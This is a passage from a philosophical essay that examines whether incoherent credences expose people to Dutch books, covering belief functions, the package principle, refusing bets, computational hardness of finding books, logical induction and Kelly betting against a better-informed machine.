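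Whether this exposes Leo to a Dutch book depends on how we turn the numbers into prices. If we treat each belief as a single price at which he will both buy and sell, a bookmaker can buy both bets from him.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Leo receives for the two bets | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Leo owes on the bet that wins | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

If Leo uses his beliefs as buying prices and the plausibilities as selling prices, he has the same price gaps as before, and the bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against him. The same is true of every belief function. We can think of the uncommitted weight as a disagreement within a committee that has one member for each way of dividing the weight among the outcomes. If Leo makes only the trades that every member approves, he is safe by the earlier argument.

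According to premise 2 of the exploitation argument, if someone's beliefs violate the axioms, a Dutch book can be made from bets that person finds acceptable. Leo's beliefs are a counterexample. They violate axiom 3, but no such Dutch book exists unless he also agrees to sell bets at the prices he would pay for them.

### Clashing credences with consistent prices

Even people with definite, incoherent credences may have coherent prices. Anna's price of $0.90 for a $1 bet on rain takes account of her credence of 0.9 in rain, but not of her equal credence in no rain. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, suggest that she should weigh what she could win by her credence in rain and what she could lose by her credence in no rain. At a price of *q* dollars, she could win 1 − *q* or lose *q*, so the bet is fair to her if

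0.9 × (1 − *q*) = 0.9 × *q*.

This gives *q* = 0.5. By the same reasoning, she would pay $0.50 for the bet on no rain, so the two bets would cost her $1 and return $1. Her credences are still incoherent, but the Dutch book no longer works against her. In general, her price for a bet is her credence in the proposition divided by the sum of her credences in the proposition and its negation.

The usual calculation gives a different answer because it assumes that someone's credence in no rain is 1 minus their credence in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this assumption, which the philosopher Brian Hedden called *Negation Coherence*, is already a large part of what the Dutch book argument is meant to prove.

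Wroński and Godziszewski prove that this rule protects an incoherent person exactly when the person has a credence of 0 in contradictions, their credences in a proposition and its negation never have opposite signs, and the resulting prices add up as axiom 3 requires. These conditions allow some very odd beliefs. In one of the paper's examples, the rule gives coherent prices to a person who has a credence of −1 in one of three possible outcomes.

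The rule can also increase a person's losses. Suppose a voter has a credence of 1/3 that each of three candidates will win, but only 1/2 that the winner will be one of any particular two. The rule sets the voter's prices at $0.40 for a bet on one candidate and $0.60 for a bet that one of two will win. A bookmaker can sell the voter separate bets on two candidates for $0.80 in total and buy the combined bet for $0.60, so the voter loses $0.20. If the voter's prices matched their credences, the same trades would cost them about $0.17. The rule doesn't help Joachim if his credences in the two negations are 0.4 and 0.7, because each credence and the credence in its negation then add up to 1, and his prices stay the same.

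There is little reason to think that many people price bets this way. Tversky and Kahneman's students made the mistake about Linda less often when choosing a bet than when judging probabilities, which suggests that people don't simply bet according to the probabilities they state. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that thinking about a bet makes people notice when it would pay. So a machine that learned someone's beliefs from their conversation or writing would still have to find out how they bet.

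### Beliefs without numbers

Masrani objects to putting numbers on beliefs. In his essay *The Credence Assumption*, he traces the practice to a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox that any measure of belief that meets certain conditions is equivalent to a probability measure. The first condition, which Masrani calls the *credence assumption*, is that each belief is represented by a real number. The second is that the number for a proposition determines the number for its negation. Leo's belief function violates this condition. The third is that the number for "P and Q" depends only on the numbers for Q and for P given Q.

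Masrani rejects the first assumption. He argues that no law of nature makes people represent uncertainty with a single number, and that doing so implies we can always compare our confidence in any two propositions, however unrelated. He also thinks that treating credences as compulsory leads to a long list of paradoxes. He writes that Dutch books "disappear once you stop granting that assumption."

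Masrani still has to make decisions, and he describes how in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters. He thinks of several options, looks for objections to each, asks other people for more objections, and chooses the option that survives best. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could work part-time or take a leave of absence, and what was wrong with the job, rather than suggesting that he compare the expected values of quitting and staying. Masrani accepts expected values where the chances and payoffs are clear, as in poker, but objects to numbers that no data or simulation supports. If one expert says that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task in the coming century, and another says 0.00001 percent, he thinks nobody has learned anything.

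A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this might work for beliefs but not for bets. The reader distinguished between a standard for good decisions and a method for making them. Expected value could be the right standard even if nobody calculates it, just as a mountaineer can measure success by altitude without thinking about altitude at every step. The reader then challenged Masrani to name the odds at which he would buy or sell bets that an event would happen, and his odds for bets that it wouldn't. The reader said that Masrani's winnings or losses would show whether the laws of probability depended on his assumptions.

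The reader later withdrew their endorsement of the comment, and the forum doesn't show why. There may no longer be anyone who holds the comment's view on reflection, but many people find this kind of challenge persuasive, so it deserves an answer.

The challenge shows very little about beliefs. If Masrani named a price, he might have made it up on the spot. Mahtani observes that people can often state a number when pressed, but that the number is arbitrary. The reader also claimed that Dutch book arguments apply whenever someone's figures for a proposition and its negation don't add up to 1, and Leo shows that this isn't so. Masrani could say that he would buy either bet for $0.05 and sell either for $0.95. No bookmaker could make a sure profit from those prices, and they would reveal almost nothing about what he believed. (He could also decline to bet, which the next section considers.)

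The challenge has more force when applied to choices. Suppose Masrani pays $0.90 for a $1 bet on rain after a good discussion on Monday, then $0.90 for a $1 bet on no rain for the same day after an equally good discussion on Tuesday. He loses $0.80, just as Anna did, even though he has never assigned a credence to anything. Giving up credences therefore doesn't prevent Dutch books, because a set of bets that loses in every outcome does so whatever the buyer was thinking. Anyone who wants to keep their money has a reason to avoid such a set.

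But avoiding a Dutch book doesn't require credences. On Tuesday, a friend could ask Masrani what would happen if he held both bets, and he could find the problem with a little arithmetic. This kind of criticism, which he recommends, would probably work well for two bets on the weather but less well for several hundred bets on overlapping events, where people might miss the losing combination. Someone who takes all their prices from one coherent set of credences is safe from finite Dutch books without having to look for them, which is a practical advantage of using numbers.

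Thornley's warning to people who don't assign probabilities therefore applies only if they accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose for certain. Having no probabilities doesn't make them accept one. It also makes them harder to exploit, because the bookmaker has to offer one bet at a time and see which ones they take, whereas a bookmaker who knows Anna's credences and knows that she bets by them can work out the whole book before the first trade.

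## Does the exploited person have to keep trading?

Anna can defeat any Dutch book by saying no. The exploitation argument rules this out with its fourth premise, the acceptance premise, according to which people take every trade that looks fair or favourable on its own, and go on taking them. The premise combines three claims about people:

- Their credences settle which bets they take.
- If they would take each of several bets separately, they will take all of them.
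- They carry on after they have seen themselves lose.

The Dutch book theorem supports none of these, because it is about prices, not behaviour. The exploitation argument needs something close to the assumption that people always take bets with an expected value of zero or more, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects as false.

### Whether credences settle which bets people take

Even if Joachim is more confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist than that she is an astrophysicist, he may not want to bet. Ramsey noticed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", so Joachim may ignore a small bet, and a large one might make him anxious or put his rent at risk. People may bet roughly in line with their credences when the stakes are somewhere in between.

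That range might be enough for someone who only wants to measure credences, but it seriously limits an exploiter. Joachim's sure loss is $0.15 per dollar staked, so taking $1,000 from him requires total stakes of about $6,667. He would probably be scared off if the bookmaker proposed this all at once, and would probably get bored if it were spread over about 667 rounds of $10.

The timing of payments also matters. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom pointed out in 2007 that the buyer of a bet pays now and collects any winnings later, while the seller has the money in the meantime. If the question about Sarah takes a year to settle and Joachim can earn 5 percent interest on his savings, a bet that pays $1 if he wins, which he thinks is 60 percent likely, is worth only about $0.57 to him today.

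David Christensen proposes a looser link between beliefs and bets in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996). On his view, a credence of 2/3 in a proposition "sanctions" a bet in which you risk $200 to win $100 if the proposition is true. Other things being equal, you should regard this bet as fair. But you don't have to make it, and if you dislike risk, making it may be irrational.

Christensen also gives a reason to doubt that the link between belief and willingness to bet could be much tighter. People can be incoherent, for example by being very confident of P but less confident of "P or Q". If they couldn't be, there would be no point in telling them to obey the probability axioms. And if a belief can fail to produce the other beliefs it should, it can presumably also fail to produce the willingness to bet that it should.

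This is awkward for the exploitation argument, which assumes that people's beliefs are incoherent but that their choices follow those beliefs almost perfectly. Someone confused enough to have Joachim's credences may well be confused about betting too. They might then accept even worse bets than their credences justify, but those losses would come from how they bet, not from their incoherent credences.

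### Asking for odds

In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*, released on 8 November 2024, Shapira tried to get odds from Masrani and Ben Chugg, a doctoral student in statistics and machine learning who hosts a podcast with Masrani. Neither sees any point in putting numbers on most of his beliefs.

Shapira imagined flipping an ordinary coin ten times at a party and getting seven heads and three tails, in no obvious pattern. He would then announce that this coin always produces exactly that sequence, and ask Masrani and Chugg to bet $1,000 on whether he was right. Masrani answered that he would just flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled this out, Masrani called the claim completely implausible but went back and forth on whether to bet, because there might be a trick. Chugg said he would probably bet against the claim if he had money to spare. Shapira then imagined a trader at the party who wanted odds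 from them, and Masrani again said he would repeat the experiment.

Shapira had more success with an offer on the coming presidential election. They could risk $10 to win $1,000 on whichever candidate they liked, and both were willing. He took this as a sign that they were roughly calculating expected values. Chugg replied that if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000, he would eventually stop wanting the bet. He didn't mind if people called the result an expected value, as long as they didn't confuse it with a figure based on data. The original bet is favourable to anyone who thinks their candidate has more than about a 1 percent chance of winning, so their willingness to take it reveals very little about their credences.

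Shapira was right to press the point, since people don't always get another flip of the coin. When they do, asking for time is a good defence against a Dutch book because it leaves the book unfinished. Suppose Joachim has bought the bet on "A and B" for $0.60 and wants to think before he sells the bet on A. The bookmaker now has an ordinary gamble and will lose $0.40 if Sarah is both an astrophysicist and an activist. The delay also gives Joachim time to discover that his credences are inconsistent, which takes a little logic but no more facts about Sarah.

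### Whether people who would take each bet would take them all

The bookmaker could avoid this risk by offering Joachim both trades at once, but Joachim would then be more likely to see what they add up to. Anna would refuse to pay a stranger $1.80 for a dollar, but her two bets on the weather amount to the same trade, so the bookmaker needs her to judge each bet separately.

The assumption that bets acceptable separately are also acceptable together is called the *package principle*. A common version says that the value of a set of bets to a person equals the sum of the values of the individual bets. Frederic Schick criticized this assumption in 1986. The value of a bet to someone can depend on what they already hold. A person who keeps track of their bets may see that the next one would lock in a loss, and they have no reason to value it as if they had made no other bets.

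The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance to buy a newspaper, but he won't make both because he might then have to walk. Defenders of the package principle can reply that he refuses to make both only because his last $2 matter more to him than the first $2. Christensen later restricted his argument to what he calls "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally.

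Weatherson (2005), in *Dutch Books and Infinity*, objects that even this restriction isn't enough. If you love strawberries and cream but don't much like either alone, the price you will pay for cream depends on whether you have strawberries. People who use belief functions can treat bets in the same way, even if they value every dollar equally. Suppose Leo is unsure whether a bridge will open on time. He will pay $0.30 for a bet that returns $1 if it does, and $0.40 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. But he would pay up to $1 for the pair, because he is certain that one of them will return $1. If he followed the package principle, he would value the pair at only $0.70, which is less than the dollar he is certain to get.

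Weatherson also describes two bets that someone could reasonably take separately but not together. Suppose a person's credence in some event is the range from 0.4 to 0.6.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +$45 | −$55 |
| Second bet | −$55 | +$45 |
| Both bets | −$10 | −$10 |

Each bet is worth between −$15 and $5 on average, depending on which credence in the range we use, so it seems permissible to take or decline either one. But taking both guarantees a loss of $10. Weatherson answers that being permitted to do each of two things doesn't always mean being permitted to do both. For example, a restaurant that lets you have soup or salad with your meal hasn't agreed to give you both.

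So the package principle looks doubtful as a rule of rationality. It may be more accurate as a prediction of how people behave when there are too many bets to keep track of. If a bookmaker spread several hundred bets over a year, most people would never add up the possible results and might accept a losing set they would have refused as a whole.

A longer book also gives people more chances to refuse. Someone who has a 95 percent chance of accepting each of 100 bets, independently of the others, will accept all of them less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per bet, they will accept all of them about 37 percent of the time. A bookmaker could sometimes compensate for a refused bet by changing the remaining ones or making the missing trade with someone else, but the profit would no longer be guaranteed from the first trade.

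### Whether people go on after losing

If a person accepts *N* rounds of a Dutch book and loses at most *L* in each round, their total loss is at most *N* × *L*. Anyone who limits both numbers therefore limits their total loss, however incoherent their beliefs are. For Anna, whose credences in rain and no rain are both 0.9, the losses are as follows.

| Each bet returns | Loss in 1 round | Loss in 3 rounds | Loss in 10 rounds |
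|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.80 | $2.40 | $8 |
| $10 | $8 | $24 | $80 |
| $100 | $80 | $240 | $800 |

Suppose she decides to stop betting once she has lost $20. With bets that return $1, she stops after 25 rounds. With bets that return $10, she stops after three, having lost $24. In general, she loses less than her limit plus the loss from the last round. This rule is little help if the bookmaker starts with bets that return $500, because she loses $400 in the first round, before she can apply it. So she also needs to limit her stakes. She can follow both rules without knowing what is wrong with her credences.

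A Dutch book should also be easier to notice than most losing games, because Anna never wins a round, whereas a roulette player who bets on red wins nearly half the time. The bookmaker could hide the pattern by mixing in ordinary gambles, so that she sometimes came out ahead. She would then be like a casino customer, and many of them keep playing even though they lose on average, so we shouldn't assume that people always stop. But casinos profit because the odds favour the house, and they would take just as much money from a customer with coherent credences who enjoyed playing.

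In an older exchange on an online forum, someone warned an admirer of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that knowledge grows through criticism, about falling into a loop of losing trades. The admirer answered that they could avoid the loop by noticing and criticising it. A defender of probabilities replied that people with coherent probabilities don't need this extra step, and that it was far from clear what would count as a valid criticism. The step does take effort, and people will sometimes forget it, but the reply doesn't show that it fails. The same defender also doubted that Dutch books happen much in real life outside the obvious contexts.

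The philosopher Nick Beckstead made a similar point about money pumps in his dissertation. He observed that we never hear about people who have been money pumped. This may be because nobody offers them the right trades, but he thought it more plausible that people don't follow their preferences so rigidly. When they see that their preferences are about to cost them money, they change those preferences or refuse to act on some of them. He concluded that money-pump arguments "do not illustrate a practical danger for humans", though being open to a pump might still be a failure of perfect rationality.

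A superintelligence would make a difference to only one of Beckstead's two explanations. It could offer people the right trades, but if he is right about how people react, they would still refuse them once they saw the problem. The lack of known victims can't tell us how well this defence would work against a patient and skilful exploiter, since people may never have faced one. The defence also depends on people seeing the pump. (The upfront pump needs only one payment, so stopping after a loss is no help against it, but its victim has to know the whole list of offers and could change their preferences on reading it.)

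### When refusing is difficult

Defenders of the exploitation argument can reply that people are not always free to refuse. Ramsey held that we are in a sense betting all our lives. When we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run, and we would stay at home if we weren't confident enough that it would. On this view, Anna would still be betting even if she refused to deal with bookmakers.

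For example, a day at an outdoor pool is worth $100 to Anna if it stays dry and nothing if it rains. A museum tour on the same day is worth $100 to her if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Neither ticket is refundable. If she is 90 percent confident that it will stay dry and also 90 percent confident that it will rain, $90 looks like a fair price for each ticket. She buys both, spending $180 on a day that will be worth $100 to her.

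Her incoherence caused this loss, since nobody tricked her or forced her to buy anything. An exploiter also needn't offer anything that looks like a bet. A machine that knew her credences and set the prices of ordinary goods could lead her into many such combinations. Without someone to arrange them, though, there is no particular reason to expect her to meet losing combinations more often than winning ones. Even with a machine arranging them, she would keep losing only if she bought both tickets and then made the same mistake next week with something else.

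Refusing to act also has drawbacks. In another forum discussion, one person suggested that people evolved a reluctance to gamble, which protects them from Dutch books. Another replied that people who can't form a belief may end up doing nothing, which is often worse than acting on a made-up probability. The second person thought the need to make decisions was a stronger reason to have probabilities than the threat of Dutch books. This seems right, because if Anna refused every uncertain deal, she could not take a job, insure her house or have an operation.

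But she doesn't have to refuse every uncertain deal to escape a Dutch book. If she sees the whole set of trades in advance, refusing them all leaves her better off whatever happens. If she has already bought the bet on rain, refusing the bet against rain leaves her with an ordinary gamble that she might win.

An exploiter could make a trade hard to refuse by controlling something that people need. Suppose a machine is the only seller of a medicine and charges $900 for it. Anna pays, but so does her neighbour, whose credences are coherent, so obeying the probability axioms would not have protected Anna from the monopoly.

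In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a more extreme case, in which a person has to post betting prices and then bet at them, while an opponent chooses the stakes and direction of every bet. According to Jackson and Pargetter, incoherence is irrational in this case, and we can extend the ban on it to all others. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara replied in 1979 that even here an incoherent person may be safe, for instance if the opponent could make a Dutch book only by knowing some very complicated logical truth. The person could also post coherent prices while keeping their incoherent credences.

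Coherent prices prevent a sure loss, but they are a weak defence against an opponent who can force people to bet. Suppose Anna's neighbour has $1,000, and an opponent with $1 million makes him bet $100 at a time on fair coin tosses until one of them runs out of money. Every bet is fair, but the neighbour has a 99.9 percent chance of losing everything. He also has a 0.1 percent chance of winning the million, so the opponent makes nothing on average. If the opponent could also predict the coin, coherence would protect the neighbour even less.

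Incoherence therefore makes forced betting more profitable for the opponent. But an opponent who can force people to bet can probably also take their money directly, and much more quickly. Most of the danger comes from this power to force people's choices, which would threaten coherent people too.

A person can also give up in advance the chance to refuse a trade. Suppose Anna gives her $1,000 of savings to a trading program and tells it to buy any $1 bet for or against rain the next day, at up to $0.90. The program will keep buying however much it loses. On the first day a bookmaker sells it 555 pairs of bets, each with one bet for rain and one against, for $999. Only one bet in each pair wins, so the program gets back $555. It puts its money into new bets each day, and after a week Anna has less than $18 left.

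This case fits the exploitation argument best. The program accepts every trade that looks fair in isolation and doesn't adjust after losses. With the coherent prices of $0.90 and $0.10, it would have been safe from any Dutch book. But Anna could also have protected most of her money with a simple instruction. If she had limited the program to spending $18 a day, it would have bought ten pairs and lost $8 a day. If she had told it not to buy any bet that would guarantee an overall loss, it would never have completed a pair, and a program can check this more reliably than she can. People would be most at risk if they gave a program inconsistent prices, a lot of money and no limits.

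### Sure losses as a sign of inconsistency

Many defenders of the Dutch book argument do not predict that incoherent people will lose money. Christensen writes that "Dutch-book vulnerability is not a real practical liability". Critics of the practical argument have pointed out that there are no clever bookmakers who know people's credences and can compel them to bet. For Christensen, the possible loss matters because it reveals an inconsistency in a person's beliefs.

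The philosopher Brian Skyrms explained the inconsistency in 1980. On his account, Ramsey and de Finetti had shown that the laws of probability are conditions for giving a betting arrangement the same value however it is described. Anna breaks these conditions. If she buys a $1 bet on no rain for $0.90, she gains $0.10 if it stays dry and loses $0.90 if it rains. If she sells a $1 bet on rain for $0.10, her gains and losses are the same. But she considers the first deal fair and would demand $0.90 instead of $0.10 for the second. She values the same deal differently depending on how it is described, whether or not anyone offers it to her.

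Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that not every violation of the probability axioms involves it. Someone who hasn't heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may be less than certain of it. If the axioms require certainty about all logical or necessary truths, this person violates them, but they needn't be valuing the same thing in two ways.

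Christensen has a different objection. Imagine creatures that have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident of P than of "P or Q", its beliefs are surely defective, even though it has no preferences that could be inconsistent. He therefore looks for the fault in the beliefs themselves. He argues that if someone could use a set of odds to inflict a sure loss, and could work out how without knowing any facts about the world, the odds are defective. If a person's beliefs sanction each of those odds as fair, the beliefs are defective too.

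This argument also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that credences justify bets only in combination with preferences, so the fault might lie in the combination rather than in the credences alone. Weatherson considers someone who hears from a generally trustworthy source that a complicated logical truth is false. It would be irrational for this person to be certain of that truth, as coherence requires, so incoherence is sometimes rational.

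In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, Mahtani doubts that the theorems can justify any principle of rationality. She argues that their meaning depends on what counts as a guaranteed loss. For example, George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name, so on the usual view it is necessarily true that Orwell is Blair. Someone who didn't know this could sell a bet that Orwell is Blair and lose money in every possible world, though perhaps not in every situation their knowledge leaves open. She examines ways to choose between such interpretations or combine them, and finds problems with each.

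Even if Christensen's version succeeds, it wouldn't establish who will lose money. Its criticism would apply in full to his creatures without preferences, which are as inconsistent as anyone. But nobody could tempt them into a trade, because they don't want anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about Dutch books. If we read them as revealing a fault in how a person values bets, it no longer matters that the person could refuse to bet or could end up with a sure gain, because the fault is in the valuations and not in their consequences. This reading may well defend the argument for probabilism against the objection that Anna can say no. But it drops the claim that she will lose anything, which a forecast of exploitation needs.

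### Making a bad choice and having credences that would require one

A choice is *dominated* if some other available choice would have been better however the world turned out. Anna's choice to buy both bets on the weather is dominated, because refusing both would have left her $0.80 richer in any weather. In *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018), Pettigrew agrees that it is irrational to make a dominated choice, but he distinguishes this from having credences that would require such a choice in one particular situation. Dutch book arguments tend to conflate the two. Someone with such credences may never face that situation, and the credences might serve her very well in the situations she does face.

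A coherent person could even do worse when faced with the Dutch book itself. Incoherent credences might lead someone to choose a small certain loss, while any coherent credences would lead them to choose a gamble that could bring a large gain or a large loss. It isn't obvious that the gamble is better. Pettigrew thinks that to show a person's credences are irrational, we need to find other credences that are sure to serve them better across the decisions they are likely to face.

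He then argues that such credences exist. He supposes that different decisions come up with certain probabilities, and scores a credence by how well its owner would do on average by following it. Suppose, for example, that someone offers Anna a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on no rain, each at a random price between $0 and $1. She buys a bet whenever it costs less than her credence. If her credence in a proposition is *p*, her average result from the bet on it is *p* − *p*²/2 if the proposition is true and −*p*²/2 if it is false.

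| Anna's credences in rain and no rain | Average result if it rains | Average result if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | +$0.09 | +$0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | +$0.25 | +$0.25 |

Her incoherent credences cost her $0.16 on average, whatever the weather. Pettigrew's general argument uses a theorem that Joel Predd and colleagues published in 2009. If the scoring meets certain conditions, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better however the world turns out, and no coherent set has an alternative that scores at least as well in every case.

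This is a better argument for probabilism than the threat of a cunning bookmaker, because it concerns all the decisions a person might face. It also describes the harm of incoherence more realistically. Anna pays too much for some bets, but nobody is draining her savings, and she still makes money on average because random prices are often low.

The argument assumes that her credences don't affect how likely she is to face each decision. That assumption would be false if a superintelligence studied her credences before choosing its offers. It could offer her both bets at just under $0.90 every day, and her losses would depend on how many days she bought them.

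## What greater knowledge and computing power add

Some inconsistencies take far more work to find than Anna's, and a superintelligence could presumably find many that a human bookmaker would miss. It would probably also know more about how events will turn out. This second advantage is the greater danger, because coherent credences don't protect people from a better-informed bettor.

### Finding the book

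*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives an example with six prices. A doctor thinks that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes. Studies show that each gene is present in 60 percent of patients, so the doctor has a credence of 0.6 that a given patient has each gene. The doctor is also certain that the patient has at least one gene from each of the three possible pairs, since anyone who lacked both genes in a pair would have at most one gene. These credences are incoherent because, if every patient has at least two of the genes, the credences for the three genes must add up to at least 2, but they add up to only 1.8.

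A bookmaker can exploit this by paying the doctor $0.60 for a $1 bet on each gene and charging the doctor $1 for a $1 bet on each pair.

| Genes the patient has | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor receives for the gene bets | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 | $1.80 |
| Doctor pays for the pair bets | −$3.00 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
| Doctor owes on the gene bets | $0 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 | −$3.00 |
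| Pair bets return | $0 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Net result | −$1.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$1.20 |

Any five of the doctor's six prices are coherent together, so someone who checked them in groups of five or fewer would find nothing wrong.

The general problem is to decide whether any probability distribution fits a given set of prices. George Boole posed it in 1854, and computer scientists call it *probabilistic satisfiability*. The obvious method is to list every combination of truth and falsehood for the basic statements and look for weights that produce the prices. Ten statements have 1,024 combinations, which a computer can easily list, but 300 statements have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

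In 1988, Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou showed that deciding whether prices are coherent is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof that *k* prices are coherent is a list of at most *k* + 1 possible outcomes, with weights that give those prices. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method that always worked would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that most computer scientists think have none. The problem is hard even when every price is $1, because the prices are then coherent only if all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is already NP-complete. Finger notes that adding probabilities can make the problem harder, since it remains NP-complete even for some kinds of statement where it is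 easy to tell whether they can all be true.

Nobody knows of a similarly short proof for every *incoherent* set of prices. A bookmaker can show someone all the stakes in a Dutch book against them, but the person may be unable to tell that it is one, because checking that they would lose in every outcome may mean searching an enormous number of outcomes.

Small books are much easier to find. Dragonevskiy points out that if we set a fixed limit on how many statements a book can involve, the time to search for one grows only as a power of the total number of statements. The search can still be slow. A thousand statements contain about 166 million groups of three and 1.4 quadrillion groups of six. A computer checking a million groups a second would get through the groups of three in under three minutes but need about 43 years for the groups of six.

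Greater computing power helps with these searches, but sometimes only a little. If a machine has to try every combination of truth and falsehood, doubling its speed lets it handle one more basic statement in the same time, and making it a million times faster adds about 20. Better methods avoid much of this work. Finger describes one that generates possible outcomes only as it needs them, and a superintelligence might well invent others. But if, as most computer scientists believe, no method can solve every NP-complete problem quickly, some sets of prices would take even a superintelligence too long to check.

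A book that is harder to find can be less profitable. The doctor loses at least $0.20 on total stakes of $6, or about three cents per dollar, while Joachim loses 15 cents per dollar through a much more obvious mistake. Computing power would therefore matter most against careful people who had already removed their simple inconsistencies. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students made a mistake that involved only two statements, so a bookmaker could easily have found it without a computer.

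### Uncertainty about mathematics

Some inconsistencies are hard to avoid because they come from not knowing what follows from what. If the axioms require certainty about every logical truth, anyone unsure of a provable theorem is incoherent. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, that fact follows from "1 + 1 = 2", as it does from any statement, so a coherent person must be at least as confident of the digit as of the sum. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that de Finetti's standard is implausibly strong. To exploit someone, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the person doesn't, so only someone who knew every logical fact would be safe.

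Exploiting incoherent beliefs is hard to distinguish from exploiting an ordinary lack of information. Suppose Tom has a credence of 0.5 in each of two statements, A and B, and thinks they are unrelated. He sells a $1 bet that A is false for $0.50, and a $1 bet that A and B are both true for $0.25. In fact, B is true whenever A is, so exactly one of the bets must win, and Tom loses $0.25.

If A and B are statements about numbers, and the buyer has proved that A implies B, this is a Dutch book. But A might instead say that a ship will dock by Friday, and B that a shop will open on Saturday, where the shop's owner has told the buyer that it will open if the ship arrives. Tom makes the same trades and loses the same amount, but now the buyer has an information advantage. The cases differ because the owner could have had other plans, whereas nothing could have stopped A from implying B in the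 first case. Given what he knows, Tom can't see this difference. Whether premise 5 of the exploitation argument excludes his loss depends on whether the buyer learned of the connection by reasoning or from the owner.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited computing power can meet. They imagine a reasoner who posts daily prices for bets on mathematical statements and has to buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a slow process announces theorems as it proves them. Aaronson, in *Stuff That’s Happened*, calls this a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

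A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the trader's possible net loss never exceeds some fixed amount, but its possible net gain has no limit. An outcome counts as possible if the theorems announced so far have not ruled it out. For example, suppose the reasoner always prices a $1 bet on "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked $5 by then. From that day on, each new bet earns a certain $0.50, so the trader's total profit grows without limit.

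The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. A trader is polynomial-time if the time it takes to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm for one. Each day the algorithm takes more traders into account, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader would make almost nothing. Such prices exist because the rules require traders to respond smoothly to prices. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at another, it would do neither at some price in between. The most the large trader can make halves each day, so its total profit never reaches $1.

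This requirement implies that a logical inductor's prices converge to coherent prices, and that the inductor learns patterns before it can prove them. If distant digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to price a bet that a distant digit is a 7 at about $0.10. If an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the inductor learns to price new ones near $1 as they come up, however long their proofs are. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests that such prices could help a program judge, before it has a proof, whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate with it.

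This seems to show that a limited reasoner can be safe from exploitation, but the theorem doesn't cover traders who can think for longer than the reasoner. The algorithm eventually includes every polynomial-time trader in its calculations, so in the long run it has to do more computing than any one of them. A person facing a superintelligence would do less computing than their opponent, so the theorem wouldn't protect them.

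The guarantee also applies only in the long run. A logical inductor can lose a large sum, as long as the losses eventually stop growing, and its prices on any particular day can be badly incoherent. Nobody can compute in general how long the inductor will take to become nearly certain of a theorem, because that would reveal which statements are provable, and no algorithm can do that. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm is not for practical use. It takes a very long time to run, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular question, such as whether to accept a bet it has been offered.

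*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023) extends similar ideas to decisions, including bets on the digits of π. Its agent considers hypotheses that each give advice and predict a reward for following it. Roughly, the agent must keep testing every hypothesis it can compute efficiently, and follow those that lead to the predicted rewards. This is closer to how people protect themselves. Someone who was repeatedly told that a series of bets was fair, but kept losing, would stop following that advice without having to find the mathematical error.

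### Knowing more about the world

Suppose a machine knows that each of a series of unrelated events is 55 percent likely, while Anna's neighbour thinks each is 50 percent likely. His credences are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against him. But he will sell the machine a $1 bet on each event for $0.50, and each bet is worth $0.55 on average.

Since the machine can lose any single bet, it has to decide how much to risk. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of their money a gambler should bet to make it grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, it is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 0.55 − 0.45, or 10 percent. The machine's capital then rises by 10 percent when it wins and falls by 10 percent when it loses, so its average growth rate per bet is

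0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) ≈ 0.005.

The capital grows by about 0.5 percent a bet, so it doubles in about 140 bets. After 1,000 bets, $1,000 would typically grow to about $150,000 if the neighbour, or other people like him, had that much to lose and kept betting.

The machine can't be sure of this profit. After 140 bets, it still has about a 28 percent chance of having less money than it started with, and after 1,000 bets the chance is about 6 percent. A Dutch book would make money from the first round, and the machine would not have to hold back nine-tenths of its capital in case it was unlucky.

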